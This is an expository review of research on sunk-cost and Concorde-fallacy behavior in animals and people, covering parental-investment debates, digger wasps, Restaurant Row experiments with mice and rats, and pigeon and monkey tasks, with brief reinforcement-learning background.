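# Sunk-cost behavior in animals and what it implies for learned agents

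## What counts as sunk-cost behavior

A sunk cost is time, effort, food or money that an agent has spent and cannot recover. Economists teach that sunk costs should not affect a decision, because they stay the same whatever the agent decides. People often let sunk costs influence them anyway, and biologists have argued since the 1970s over whether other animals do too.

Suppose two mice are waiting for the same food, and each has 10 seconds left to wait. One accepted a delay of 15 seconds and has waited 5, and the other accepted 25 seconds and has waited 15. Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022) use this comparison to study mice, rats and people in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*. If everything ahead of the two mice really is equal, but the one that has waited longer is less likely to leave, then it shows sunk-cost sensitivity, meaning that the time it has already waited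 affects its choice. A forward-looking agent, whose choice depends only on what it can expect from now on, would treat the two situations alike.

Two related terms differ in meaning from sunk-cost behavior. Biologists use "Concorde fallacy", named after the supersonic airliner, for cases where past investment instead of expected future benefit determines present investment. Over-persistence is broader and includes any case of continuing after the evidence shows that stopping would be better. An animal that overestimates the food it will get by continuing will over-persist even if it ignores the time it has already spent.

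### A rule with one adjustable number

Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, turn the idea into a rule. Their agent pays a cost at each step toward a goal and may stop before any step. It continues if

expected payoff of continuing > −λ × cost already spent

The expected payoff of continuing is the chance of reaching the reward times the size of the reward, minus the costs still to come. Stopping yields zero, but the agent may also count its past costs as a loss if it stops, and the number λ (lambda) sets how much it does so. For a forward-looking agent, λ is zero, so past costs don't affect the decision.

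Suppose an agent has spent 9 and can expect to lose 2 by continuing. With λ = 0, it compares −2 with 0 and stops. With λ = 1/3, it counts stopping as a loss of 3, a third of what it spent, so it continues. If it had spent only 3, it would count stopping as a loss of 1 and stop, even though its prospects would be the same.

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a slot machine that pays $10 with a probability of one third. The casino charges $3 for the first round as a promotion and $4 for the second. On average the player gains 33 cents in the first round and loses 67 cents in the second, so a forward-looking gambler plays once and leaves. For a gambler with λ = 1/3 who loses the first round, quitting feels like losing $1, so the gambler plays the second. That plan loses about 11 cents on average. A gambler who knew of this weakness in advance would refuse even the first round, although it is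 a good bet on its own.

The bias can also compound. Suppose no reward is left to win and an agent with λ = 1/3 has already spent 9. It will spend up to 3 more to put off stopping. Having spent 12, it will then spend up to 4 more, which brings the total to 16. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the agent's losses can grow exponentially with the number of steps if, at each step, it expects to quit after the next one.

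The rule describes choices without specifying what causes them. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar, while a rival already sold a better one. When the company had spent $10 million and the work was 90 percent done, 41 of 48 students chose to finish it. When nothing had been spent, 10 of 60 chose to start. Other students who read the same stories estimated the plane's chance of financial success, and the average was 41 out of 100 when the money had been spent and 34 when it had not. Some of the greater willingness to continue may therefore come from a more optimistic forecast, which would raise the left side of the rule without changing λ. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the forecast caused the decision or resulted from it.

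### Making the future equal

The hard part of testing for sunk-cost behavior is keeping future prospects the same while past investment varies. With people, an experimenter can do this by randomly assigning the price each person pays. Arkes and Blumer did so at a university theater, where the first 60 buyers of season tickets were randomly charged the full price of $15 or given a discount of $2 or $7. They excluded six buyers who had come as couples. Because prices were assigned at random, the groups should have expected to enjoy the plays equally. Over the first five plays, the full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ reliably.

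This is weak evidence. The early difference was significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, and the analysis of the whole season found no significant effect of price. The study is valuable mainly for its design, which made the price people paid independent of how much they wanted to go.

The waiting mice offer no such guarantee, since each mouse chose to accept its delay. Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* with a commuter at a coffee shop. She joins a very long line only on mornings when she badly wants the coffee. If we compare days when she has the same wait remaining, she will be less likely to leave on the days when she has already waited longest, because those are the days when she wanted the coffee most, even though she ignores the time she has spent. Statisticians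 call this attrition bias, a false effect that arises because the cases that remain differ from those that dropped out. Redish and colleagues deny that it explains their results, but both sides accept that the test must compare animals that want the food equally as well as having the same wait remaining.

### Three effects that share a name

Writers use "sunk cost" for at least three effects, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

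λ describes persistence after an investment. In *Sunk Cost*, Pattison, Zentall and Watanabe (2012) trained eight pigeons to peck lit keys for grain. One color required 30 pecks and another required 15. Partway through the 30, the birds could finish that task on a side key or switch to the 15-peck color on another side key, so both choices required moving. When both choices required 15 more pecks, the pigeons stayed with the task they had started 70.6 percent of the time. Under the rule, staying and switching had the same payoff, so any λ above zero would favor staying. After 10 pecks, staying required 20 more and switching required 15, yet the birds still stayed 43.8 percent of the time. A bird would need a λ above one half to accept five extra pecks because of the ten it had already made, although a bird that misjudged the number of pecks remaining might make the same choice.

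A different effect appears when the animal chooses after the work is over. In Kacelnik and Marsh's *Cost can increase preference in starlings* (2002), birds flew either 16 one-meter flights or 4 to reach colored keys that gave identical food. When they could later choose between the two colors without flying, most preferred the color that had gone with more work. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, call this raised value equivalent to the sunk-cost effect in humans. The two effects are similar, but in this test the starling has done no work toward either key when it chooses, and it has no course to abandon. The sunk cost is zero for both keys, so the rule predicts indifference for any λ. The bird shows history-dependent valuation, meaning that the value it gives an option depends on how it reached or learned about that option, beyond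 what that history lets it predict about the future.

Effort justification concerns how people rate an outcome after suffering or working for it. *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation* recounts a classic experiment in which the psychologists Aronson and Mills had women read either very or mildly embarrassing sexual material to join a group discussion. The women who read the very embarrassing material rated the discussion more favorably. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people find it uncomfortable to have suffered for little, so they raise their opinion of the outcome. The experiment measured the women's opinions, and none of them had to decide whether to continue or quit.

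### When the past should count

A forward-looking agent may still take its past into account. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that people can rationally respond to sunk costs because those costs carry information, quitting affects reputation, and money and time are limited. Reputation matters little to a lone forager, but information, limited resources and changes in the animal's own condition matter a great deal.

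When it is unclear how long a job will take, the time already invested is a clue to how much remains, and that clue can favor either continuing or quitting. Pattison and colleagues describe an experiment by Navarro and Fantino in which half the trials produced food after 10 pecks and the rest required 40, 80 or 160. Ten pecks without food therefore meant at least 30 more, while a fresh trial offered an even chance of food after 10, so a pigeon that could keep track of its pecks had a reason to quit and start again. The pigeons generally did so when a signal showed how many pecks they had made, but generally persisted without the signal.

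Past spending can also be useful evidence when memory is limited. In Baliga and Ely's *Mnemonomics* (2011), an investor who has forgotten a project's original forecast can infer from a large outlay that the project once looked good. Consistent with this, subjects in their experiment leaned toward the Concorde pattern when the experimenters limited their memory, and toward the opposite pattern when they did not. Coleman and Gross (1991) argue that animal parents can similarly use past investment, along with clues such as brood size, to estimate how many surviving offspring they can still expect.

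Past effort or waiting also changes an animal's physical condition. A bird that has just flown a long way has used energy, so the same food may now benefit it more. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) showed with starlings that such differences in condition can make consistent choices look irrational. This is a small concern for the waiting mice, since ten more seconds can hardly make a mouse hungrier. It is a larger concern when the animal has exercised hard or missed a meal.

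Past effort can also use up the resources needed to pursue an alternative. A bird that has worked at one patch until dusk may not have enough daylight left to reach a better one, in which case it does well to stay. In all these cases, the past matters because it gives information about the future or changes it. A fair test must hold those effects equal before researchers can count any remaining difference as sunk-cost sensitivity.

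### The vocabulary of learning

Much of the argument concerns how an animal or a machine comes to value things, so this report uses terms from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error. A state is the agent's situation as the agent represents it. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onward, minus future costs.

Kleinberg and colleagues use a function of this kind for their unbiased agent. A position's value is zero if stopping is best. Otherwise, it is the average value of the possible next positions minus the cost of the step. The function does not include past costs. An agent with λ above zero must track its total past costs as well as its position to decide whether to continue.

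Temporal-difference learning learns a value function from experience. After each step, the agent adds the reward it received to its estimate for the new state, then moves its estimate for the previous state toward that sum. Suppose it valued a state at 4, received a penalty of 1 (a reward of −1) for moving, and arrived in a state it values at 7. The sum is 6, so the prediction error is 2, and an agent that corrects half of each error raises its old estimate from 4 to 5. Engineers often set such penalties on purpose when they train artificial agents. A step cost is a penalty for each action, and a compute cost is a penalty for each unit of computation.

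The circumstances of learning can affect the learned values, even though nothing in this procedure adds up past costs. In *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020) simulated learners whose prediction error depends on hunger. The learners later preferred the option they had encountered while hungry, whether or not they were hungry when they chose. Real animals show the same preference.

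### Four views

Researchers disagree about how to interpret apparent sunk-cost behavior in animals. Some argue that natural selection rules out the Concorde fallacy, so an animal that seems to honor its past investment is responding to expected future benefit. Redish and colleagues argue that mice, rats and people do count the time they have spent, and quit less readily because of it. Kacelnik and colleagues argue that past experience has its effect earlier, when an animal learns what a reward is worth under a particular degree of need or effort and stores that value for later use. Others argue that rules that depend on history work well in the wild, where food usually does an animal more good when it is hungry or has worked hard, and that these rules look foolish only when an experimenter breaks that connection.

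## The case that natural selection leaves no room for the fallacy

Natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, and an animal cannot leave more by basing its decisions on what it has already invested. Many biologists have therefore concluded that evolution should remove any tendency to do so. They first developed this argument in a dispute about when a parent should abandon its young.

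### Why a parent might desert

*Parental Investment and Sexual Selection* (Trivers, 1972) defines parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving but leaves the parent less able to invest in others. Trivers measured investment by this reduction in the parent's ability to invest in other offspring, not by energy used. A bird that drives a predator from its nest may use little energy, but the defense is a large investment because the bird risks its life and every brood it might still raise.

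Trivers then imagined a pair of birds and added up what each had invested as the season went on. Just after mating, the female has committed her eggs and the male has invested almost nothing. If he leaves, he loses less than she does if the brood dies, and he gains offspring without investing more if she raises some of the young alone. Because she has more to lose, selection should make her more likely to stay, which makes leaving safer for him. Trivers concluded that the parent who has invested less so far is tempted to desert.

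Later in the season, when both parents have invested heavily, either can put the other in what Trivers called a "cruel bind" by leaving. The remaining parent has invested so much that it would lose a great deal by leaving too. Trivers gave the example of two neighboring pairs of wrens whose young left the nest at the same time. The adults could not tell the young apart, so both pairs fed all six. Then one pair left to raise another brood, and the other pair kept feeding them all.

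Some considerations in this account concern only the future, such as the female's chance of raising the young alone and the male's chance of breeding elsewhere, but the appeal to past investment does not. Trivers wrote that a human mother can stop caring for her child after pregnancy, but that "doing so wastes her investment up until then". A parent that stays to avoid such waste is basing its decision on a sunk cost.

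### The reply

Dawkins and Carlisle (1976) objected to Trivers's reasoning in *Parental Investment, Mate Desertion and a Fallacy*, comparing it to the British government's spending on Concorde. Past investment is the same whether the parent stays or leaves, so the parent should compare only how many surviving offspring it can still expect from each choice.

Suppose a parent would add two survivors to its present brood by staying, but could raise one and a half elsewhere by leaving. It should stay, whether it has put in a day's work or a month's. If it could raise two and a half elsewhere, it should leave, regardless of the work already done.

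Some parents might inherit a tendency to choose the course with the better prospects, while others inherit a tendency to stay with any brood they have already invested heavily in. The second group will sometimes stay when leaving would produce more young. On average they will have fewer descendants, so their tendency should disappear over many generations.

Boucher (1977) reached the same conclusion independently in *On Wasting Parental Investment*. Selection acts on the offspring an animal goes on to produce, so avoiding waste has no value of its own.

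This reply can account for much of the behavior Trivers described. Chicks that a parent has fed for three weeks are usually close to independence. They need less further work than newly laid eggs and are more likely to survive, so a forward-looking parent would also be more reluctant to leave them. Past investment and future prospects rise together, so an observer who records only past investment could easily mistake it for the cause of the parent's reluctance.

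Dawkins and Carlisle also gave a different account of the cruel bind, in which the parent that can leave first has the advantage. When fertilization happens inside the female, the male can leave while she still carries the eggs. In many fish, the female releases her eggs before the male fertilizes them, so she can leave first. The pattern of care in fish fits this account. Kokko and Jennions (2008), in *Parental investment, sexual selection and sex ratios*, report that among fish genera with parental care, care by males alone, by both parents and by females alone occurs in a ratio of 9:3:1. But they favor another explanation, that a male fish guarding eggs can still attract new mates and so gives up less by caring than males of most other animals do.

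### Two wasps and one burrow

In 1980 Dawkins and Brockmann described an animal that seemed to commit the error Dawkins had said selection should remove. Their paper, *Do Digger Wasps Commit the Concorde Fallacy?*, examined fights between female great golden digger wasps. A female digs a burrow, stocks it with katydids (insects related to crickets) that she has paralyzed, and lays a single egg there. According to a summary on the blog Cunabulum (2010), Brockmann recorded the wasps' behavior at three sites over six breeding seasons and found two females stocking the same burrow in 5 to 15 percent of cases.

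This sharing is probably accidental. Wasps often abandon burrows that have become temporarily unsuitable, so a wasp can save herself the digging by moving into one. She does not distinguish an abandoned burrow from one whose owner is out hunting. Since both wasps spend most of their time away, they meet only by chance. When they meet, they fight for 2 to 16 minutes, and the loser often leaves and never returns.

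When two wasps fight over a burrow, the winner keeps it and all the katydids in it, no matter who caught them. This saves her days of digging and hunting. Both wasps are therefore fighting for the same prize, so Dawkins and Brockmann expected a wasp's effort to depend on the total number of katydids in the burrow.

A fight ends when one wasp gives up, so its length shows how long the loser was willing to go on. Dawkins and Brockmann found that this depended on how many katydids the loser had brought in herself, rather than on the total. The wasps seemed to fight according to what they had already spent rather than what they could win. Fagerström (1982) notes in *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy* that the wasp that had contributed less was also more likely to give up.

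Dawkins later interpreted the behavior more favorably in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). *How to Rescue the Concorde Fallacy* (Jokela and Vuorisalo, 1992) quotes his suggestion that it may be "an optimum, given certain constraints". The proposed constraint is that a wasp cannot count the katydids in a burrow, although she has some record of how many she has brought.

The number of katydids a wasp has brought to the burrow then helps her estimate the total there. Suppose rivals bring two on average, however many she has brought. If she has brought one, she can expect to find three, and if she has brought four, she can expect six. If she has no other information, she does best to fight harder when she has brought more. She is then a forward-looking agent with poor information, much like the forgetful investor in *Mnemonomics*.

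This explanation is plausible, but the fights alone cannot confirm it. A wasp that catches many katydids may also be a stronger fighter, so she would hold out longer even if she kept no track of her past work. It is also too easy to propose a constraint after the fact. Without independent evidence that wasps cannot judge the contents of a burrow, almost any harmful mistake could be explained as the best an animal can do. A direct test would be to add or remove katydids while both wasps are away and see whether the next fight changes.

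Cunabulum also retells a famous anecdote about how rigidly these wasps can behave. A wasp leaves her katydid at the entrance while she inspects the burrow. Each time an observer moved the prey a few inches during the inspection, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, on one occasion forty times. An animal this rigid might well fight by a simple rule, but the anecdote doesn't show whether she can tell a full burrow from an empty one.

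### Williams' principle

Dawkins and Brockmann assumed that a burrow is worth the same to both wasps. That assumption fails if one wasp's earlier work has left it less able to reproduce in the future.

In 1985, Sargent and Gross, in *Parental investment decision rules and the Concorde fallacy*, analyzed this possibility with a rule they called Williams' principle, after the biologist George Williams. At each point in its life, an animal should maximize

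remaining lifetime reproduction = survivors expected from the present brood + survivors expected from all future broods

Extra effort by a parent helps more of its current offspring survive but reduces the number it is likely to have later. A parent should therefore add effort until one more unit would lose as many future offspring as it saves now. This rule depends only on future consequences, not on past investment. But if raising young reduces a parent's capacity to reproduce later, a parent that has invested more in the past is likely to have fewer future offspring, and that can change what it should do for its current brood.

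Coleman and Gross show how this undermines a common type of experiment. Some female birds start with two eggs and others with four. Partway through, the experimenter removes two eggs from each larger clutch, so every female has two left. The experimenter then presents a dummy predator and compares how fiercely the females defend their nests. If the females that began with four eggs defended more, researchers usually concluded that they were committing the Concorde fallacy, reasoning that these females had put more effort into incubation and everything else was equal.

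According to Coleman and Gross, incubating four eggs has strained those females more, so they can expect fewer offspring in later broods. Suppose that defending the nest adds half a survivor to the present brood on average, but carries a one in ten chance that the female dies and loses all her later broods. A female that could expect six more offspring from those broods loses 0.6 offspring on average by defending, which is more than the 0.5 she gains, so she should hold back. A female that could expect only four loses 0.4 and should defend. The second female behaves as the Concorde fallacy predicts, even though she is weighing only her future prospects.

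Coleman and Gross call the Concorde fallacy a misleading concept because an animal's past investment can influence its present investment without the animal making an error. Biologists had been testing the hypothesis that any such influence is the fallacy, but under Williams' principle it can be part of maximizing future reproduction.

The expected influence of past investment depends on the animal's circumstances. If a parent has a fixed lifetime store of energy, any energy it has used is no longer available for future reproduction. But if a lucky week of foraging can refill the store, or if the number of young that survive depends largely on the weather, past investment predicts much less about future reproduction. Coleman and Gross accept that its effect may then be small.

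Coleman and Gross's treatment of danger shows that the concept of the Concorde fallacy still has some use. They describe a male fish that can defend his young against a large predator at some risk of being eaten. Before he acts, he should weigh that risk against all the young he might father later. Once he has driven the predator away and survived, the danger is over and he has lost only energy. Coleman and Gross say that only this lost energy should affect his later decisions. A fish that afterwards guarded his brood more closely because he had risked his life for it would therefore be committing the Concorde fallacy by their own standard.

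A second difficulty is that Williams' principle does not always favor investing more after having invested more. In the example of the two females, defending puts a share of future reproduction at risk, so a female has less to lose as that future shrinks. When investing uses up energy, a parent may instead have more to lose. A bird close to exhaustion may lose a whole future brood by using reserves that would make little difference to a well-fed bird.

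Attempts to restate Trivers's argument face the same difficulty. Kokko and Jennions agree that the original version, in which females care for the young because they have more past investment to lose, commits the Concorde fallacy. In the restated version, a mother's earlier investment has lowered her reproductive value (the number of surviving offspring she can still expect), which makes her present brood relatively more important. The logic is sound, but Kokko and Jennions consider it a weak explanation of why females usually provide more care. If care is demanding, it is not clear that the parent in worse condition should be the one to continue.

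They also reject the idea that a male should leave because he can replace a lost brood faster than the female can. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so if 100 males and 100 females produce 300 young, each sex averages three per adult, however many eggs the males could fertilize. Individual males may do far better than the average, and the averages for the two sexes differ when there are unequal numbers of adult males and females. The size of the parents' initial investments does not by itself determine which parent should leave.

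### The 1992 letters

Jokela and Vuorisalo replied that Coleman and Gross had largely repeated what Dawkins said about the wasps in 1982, namely that an apparent mistake may be the best choice under certain constraints. They also wanted to keep the concept of the Concorde fallacy by limiting it to short periods. They proposed that an animal commits the fallacy if it continues a well-defined activity after the cost exceeds the benefit, even if it later makes up the loss through some other activity.

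This definition is simple to apply, but it leaves out past investment altogether. Jokela and Vuorisalo had in effect defined over-persistence.

In their published reply, Coleman and Gross illustrated their disagreement with Dawkins using a burrow with five katydids, two from wasp A and three from wasp B. In Dawkins's account, B fights harder because she can't count all five and her larger contribution leads her to a higher estimate. Coleman and Gross argued that B should fight harder even if both wasps knew the exact number. She has used more of her lifetime supply of time and energy on hunting, so she is less able to collect another five, and the burrow is worth more to her. They credited Fagerström with making this point earlier.

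If wasps could learn the total, the difference between A and B should disappear under Dawkins's explanation but remain under Coleman and Gross's. Their explanation also requires that catching a single katydid has a large enough effect to matter over the rest of a wasp's life, and neither letter reports a measurement of that effect. B might also be the better hunter, in which case catching three katydids may have taken her less effort than catching two took A.

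Coleman and Gross saw little value in the new definition, which excluded the trade-off between present and future reproduction. They insisted that the trade-off applies to brief decisions as well as whole lives, and cited bluegill sunfish defending their young against predators. Later field studies of nest defense tried to vary past investment and the value of the brood separately, as Sargent and Gross had recommended.

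### Are people less rational than animals?

Arkes and Ayton (1999) reviewed both biological and psychological research in *The Sunk Cost and Concorde Effects*. They argued that the Concorde fallacy in animals and the sunk cost effect in people are the same error. They concluded that none of the animal studies contained an unambiguous case of it. When an animal appeared to honor its past investment, the investment had usually also changed its prospects or given it information about them.

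They then turned to children. Much of their evidence came from versions of a problem that Tversky and Kahneman (1981) had given to adults in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Some imagined arriving at a theater and finding that they had lost a $10 bill, and 88 percent of them said they would still pay $10 for a ticket. Others imagined that they had lost a $10 ticket, and only 46 percent of them said they would buy another. The loss is $10 in both cases, and so is the price of seeing the play. Young children given similar problems were less inclined than older people to treat the two losses differently, which is closer to what economic theory recommends.

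Arkes and Ayton explained the pattern by proposing that people learn a rule against waste as they grow up. The rule is usually good advice, since throwing away usable food or abandoning half-finished work often does lose something. But adults also apply it where stopping would waste nothing more. Young children have not yet absorbed the rule and animals never learn it, so neither makes the error. Arkes and Blumer had already suggested in 1985 that people continue failing projects because they don't want to appear wasteful.

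The evidence about children supports the conclusion only indirectly. Refusing to replace a lost ticket differs from persisting with a failing project, since the adults who took the lost ticket's cost into account gave up the play. Young children might also treat the two losses alike because they don't connect the lost ticket with the price of the new one, rather than because they reason better about costs.

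Later experiments, such as Pattison and colleagues' with pigeons and Redish and colleagues' with mice and rats, most strongly challenge the claim that animals don't commit the fallacy. If these animals do show sunk-cost sensitivity, a learned rule against waste cannot fully explain the fallacy, because nobody has taught them such a rule.

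## The case that animals count the cost already spent

To test whether the time or effort an animal has already spent affects its choices, an experimenter has to make sure the animal knows how much more is required. That is hard to do with a digger wasp or a nesting bird. A laboratory task called Restaurant Row uses a sound to signal how much is still required, and most of the recent evidence that mice and rats are sensitive to sunk costs comes from this task.

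### A maze with four restaurants

Sweis, Thomas and Redish (2018) describe the task in detail in *Mice learn to avoid regret*. A hungry mouse runs around a square maze with four feeding sites, or "restaurants", which it must visit in order. Each restaurant always supplies the same flavor of pellet, different from the other three. The mouse has one hour to earn all its food for the day, so time it spends at one restaurant leaves less for the others.

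Each restaurant has an offer zone and a wait zone. When the mouse enters the offer zone, it hears a tone that signals a delay of 1 to 30 seconds, chosen at random for each visit. Higher tones mean longer delays. The mouse can skip the offer by going on to the next restaurant or accept it by stepping into the wait zone. The countdown starts only when it enters the wait zone, and the pitch falls as the remaining time shrinks. The mouse gets a pellet if it waits until the end. If it leaves earlier, it loses the offer and gets nothing for the time it waited.

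The experimenters introduced long delays gradually. Every delay lasted one second in the first week, and the maximum rose in stages until it reached 30 seconds on day 18. At that point the mice accepted most offers, quit many of them, and ate much less. Over the next two weeks they restored their food intake by running more laps, and they learned to quit while much of the wait remained. Later they made more of their choices in the offer zone. The mice were using the tones and treating time as scarce, whatever errors they made.

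People do a similar task on a computer. For 30 minutes they move among four galleries of short video clips, which show kittens, dancing, landscapes and bicycle accidents. A download bar shows the delay before the next clip, but it does not start to shrink until the person accepts the wait. The person can quit during the download and move to the next gallery.

### Time waited and time remaining

Sweis, Abram and colleagues ran these tasks with 32 mice, 10 rats and 65 students (*Sensitivity to "sunk costs" in mice, rats, and humans*, 2018). They calculated how often subjects went on to earn the reward, given how long they had already waited and how long they had left. All three species were more likely to stay when less time remained, as any forward-looking agent would be. But when the time remaining was the same, they were also more likely to stay if they had already waited longer. An agent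 with λ above zero would show the same pattern.

Time in the offer zone had no such effect, although it came out of the same limited session. Sweis and colleagues considered two theories in which waiting makes a reward more attractive, either because the animal's energy runs down or because food contrasts increasingly with its current state. Both theories seem to predict that time in the offer zone should count as well. Hunger is also unlikely to explain why students kept waiting for videos. Sweis and colleagues concluded that animals count the time they have spent only after they commit to an offer.

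Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish (2021), in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, found that people took longest to decide about offers close to the limit of what they would accept, which complicates the comparison between the two zones. A person who stays long in the offer zone may have accepted only half-heartedly and so be more likely to quit later. This could cancel out a sunk-cost effect in the offer zone, so that none appears in the results.

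Redish and colleagues describe two versions of the maze that give better evidence that commitment matters. Neither had offer zones, and the countdown began as soon as a rat arrived. In one, each restaurant kept the same delay all day, so the rat knew what to expect after one lap. These rats ran quickly past the restaurants they were going to skip, as if they had already decided, and at the others, the time they had waited affected their persistence immediately. In the other version, the delay was random. The rats slowed down at every restaurant and took a few seconds to decide, and the time they had waited began to affect their persistence only after about five seconds.

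The mouse data fit this account less well. When mice had not yet learned to use the offer zone, their waiting time also began to matter only after a few seconds, but the best-fitting model then included those first seconds in the sunk cost, while the best-fitting model for rats excluded them. Neither model fit much better than a straight line, so this difference between the species is uncertain.

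### Reluctance to correct a mistake

Redish and colleagues also found that past waiting mattered mainly while the time remaining was above the animal's threshold for that flavor, the longest delay it would usually accept. Suppose a mouse's threshold for banana is 18 seconds, but it accepts a delay of 28. For the first ten seconds, the time remaining is above its threshold, and the time it has already waited makes it less likely to quit. Once the countdown falls below 18 seconds, the effect of past waiting largely disappears.

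One proposed explanation is that quitting corrects a mistake, and that the mistake becomes harder to correct as the wasted time grows. A simpler possibility is that animals seldom quit anyway when the remaining wait is short, so past waiting can do little to make them more persistent. The pattern held for two groups of mice, for rats and for two groups of people tested online, but the difference was not significant among the students tested in person.

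This finding also limits what the example of two mice with 10 seconds left can show. If their threshold is 18 seconds, the remaining wait is now a good deal for both, and the mouse that has waited 15 seconds should be barely more likely to stay than the one that has waited 5. The case for sunk-cost sensitivity is strongest when the animal would be better off leaving.

The subjects also seemed to value rewards more when they had waited longer for them. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Both Mice and Men Struggle to Abandon Their Best-Laid Plans*, people gave more five-star ratings to videos after long waits, and rodents stayed longer beside the feeder after eating. Sweis suggested that the subjects were justifying the wait after the fact. But people and mice are also willing to wait longer for something they already like, and lingering beside an empty feeder is a very indirect measure of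 enjoyment.

### Could the animals be unsure how long was left?

Restaurant Row's main strength is its tone, which keeps the animal informed about the remaining delay. In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, Watzek and Brosnan (2020) conclude from Restaurant Row that uncertainty about the remaining cost cannot explain sunk-cost behavior in every setting.

A mouse might hear only roughly the pitch that signals its delay, in which case the time it has already waited helps it estimate how much is left. If every delay from 1 to 30 seconds is equally likely, a mouse that has waited 5 seconds has between 1 and 25 left, or 13 on average. A mouse that has waited 15 has between 1 and 15 left, or 8 on average. A mouse that is unsure of the pitch should therefore expect the food sooner the longer it has waited. A forward-looking mouse with imperfect hearing would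 then appear to honor sunk costs.

In the experiment where each restaurant kept the same delay all day, past waiting had a weaker effect, as one would expect if uncertainty were partly responsible, but the effect did not disappear. It also appears in people, who can see a download bar and have less reason to be unsure. Uncertainty could therefore enlarge the effect without being its only cause.

When the 2018 results came out, Redish told Scientific American that the study was "one data point". There are now several more, including another 32 mice and three groups of people tested mostly or entirely online, but nearly all of them come from the original researchers and their collaborators. Individuals vary widely, and some show no sensitivity to sunk costs. Ott and colleagues' objection about attrition bias applies to all these experiments.

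### Distracted people

If people stay because of the time they have waited, they presumably have to notice that time passing. Kazinka and colleagues found evidence for this by accident. To stop participants from doing something else during the delays in the online video task, they added a yellow button that darkened every 7 to 10 seconds. Participants had two seconds to click it. They had usable data from 259 people who did the original task and 280 who did the version with the button, and then excluded 33 who preferred long delays to short ones.

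In the original version, the effect of past waiting depended on how much time was left. It was not significant when averaged over all remaining times, and it appeared only after about five seconds of waiting. In the version with the button, past waiting had no detectable effect. The difference between the versions was also significant. That test was needed because an effect can, by chance, be significant in one group and not in another.

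The distracted participants quit only 1.3 percent of the offers they had accepted, compared with 3.1 percent in the original version, but their persistence did not depend on how long they had waited.

The result is hard to interpret because people finished almost 99 percent of what they started, so the experiment had little chance of detecting that they finish even more often after a long wait. Kazinka and colleagues suggest that the button took up the attention people needed to reconsider their choice. It may also have made waiting less pleasant, since people who had to watch it accepted slightly fewer offers (69.6 percent, compared with 73.4 percent). Those who accepted may have been more certain that they wanted the video.

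### Changing the mouse brain

Brain experiments can also test whether accepting an offer and sticking with it depend on different processes. Kazinka and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers used light to alter the strength of a connection in mice between the prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. Afterwards the mice were less willing to quit and more sensitive to the time they had waited, but their decisions in the offer zone did not change.

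Durand-de Cuttoli, Issler and colleagues (2025), in *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex*, studied the molecule LINC00473 in the same part of the brain. It is a long noncoding RNA, so cells do not use it to make a protein. Earlier researchers had found less of it in the prefrontal cortex of women with depression, and had made female mice more resilient to stress by adding it to the same region of their brains.

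Some of the 40 mice received a virus that made their prefrontal neurons produce the RNA LINC00473, while the rest received a virus carrying only a fluorescent protein. All the mice then spent 45 days on Restaurant Row, with half an hour a day to earn their food. The RNA affected their decisions in the wait zone, including their sensitivity to sunk costs, but not their initial decisions about offers. The effects differed between males and females. Females with the added RNA quit more often and ran more laps when food became scarce.

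Both experiments support the idea that animals use different processes before and after they commit, but they are weaker evidence about what happens in the wait zone. A change in the prefrontal cortex might alter how much weight a mouse gives to past waiting, or how much its desire for food fluctuates during the delay. Either effect could change how often the mouse quits and how its quitting varies with time.

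### Pigeons and monkeys

In other experiments the animal must work for its reward and often cannot tell how much work remains. Navarro and Fantino's pigeons persisted mainly when no signal showed how many pecks they had made. Uncertainty alone can explain this, because a bird that has lost count does not know that its prospects have become worse. Watzek and Brosnan report that pigeons and rats also persist less when finishing takes many more responses than starting again, and they cite one experiment in which rats did not show the sunk-cost effect.

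Watzek and Brosnan adapted the pigeon task for capuchin monkeys and rhesus macaques. Each monkey used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving circle. It received a food pellet after one second of tracking in half the trials, after five seconds in a quarter, and after seven seconds in the rest. It could end a trial at any time by letting the cursor slip off the circle, which immediately started a new one. Thirteen capuchins and six macaques completed the training.

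At the start of a trial, a monkey can expect to track for

½ × 1 + ¼ × 5 + ¼ × 7 = 3.5 seconds

If a monkey has tracked for one second without getting a pellet, it needs to track for another four or six seconds, or five on average. It should let go and start again, because half of all trials deliver a pellet within the first second, so a monkey that always lets go after one second needs only two seconds of tracking per pellet on average. But if a monkey has tracked for five seconds without a pellet, it is certain to get one in two more, and it should finish.

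The monkeys completed almost all the one-second trials but far fewer of the longer ones. They completed fewer long trials as testing went on, but both species continued to finish at least a quarter of them. Macaques persisted more than capuchins. In one condition, the background turned light gray after one second and dark gray after five. Both species gave up more often in this condition, especially the capuchins, but they still finished many trials they should have abandoned.

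Uncertainty about the length of the trial therefore explains some of the monkeys' persistence. It is less able to explain the rest, because the gray background signaled when to quit. Still, the calculation includes only the time spent tracking. A monkey that let go had to catch the circle again, and the months or days of practice before the test had taught it that holding on always led to a reward. Either could make a monkey persist even if it ignored the time it had already spent.

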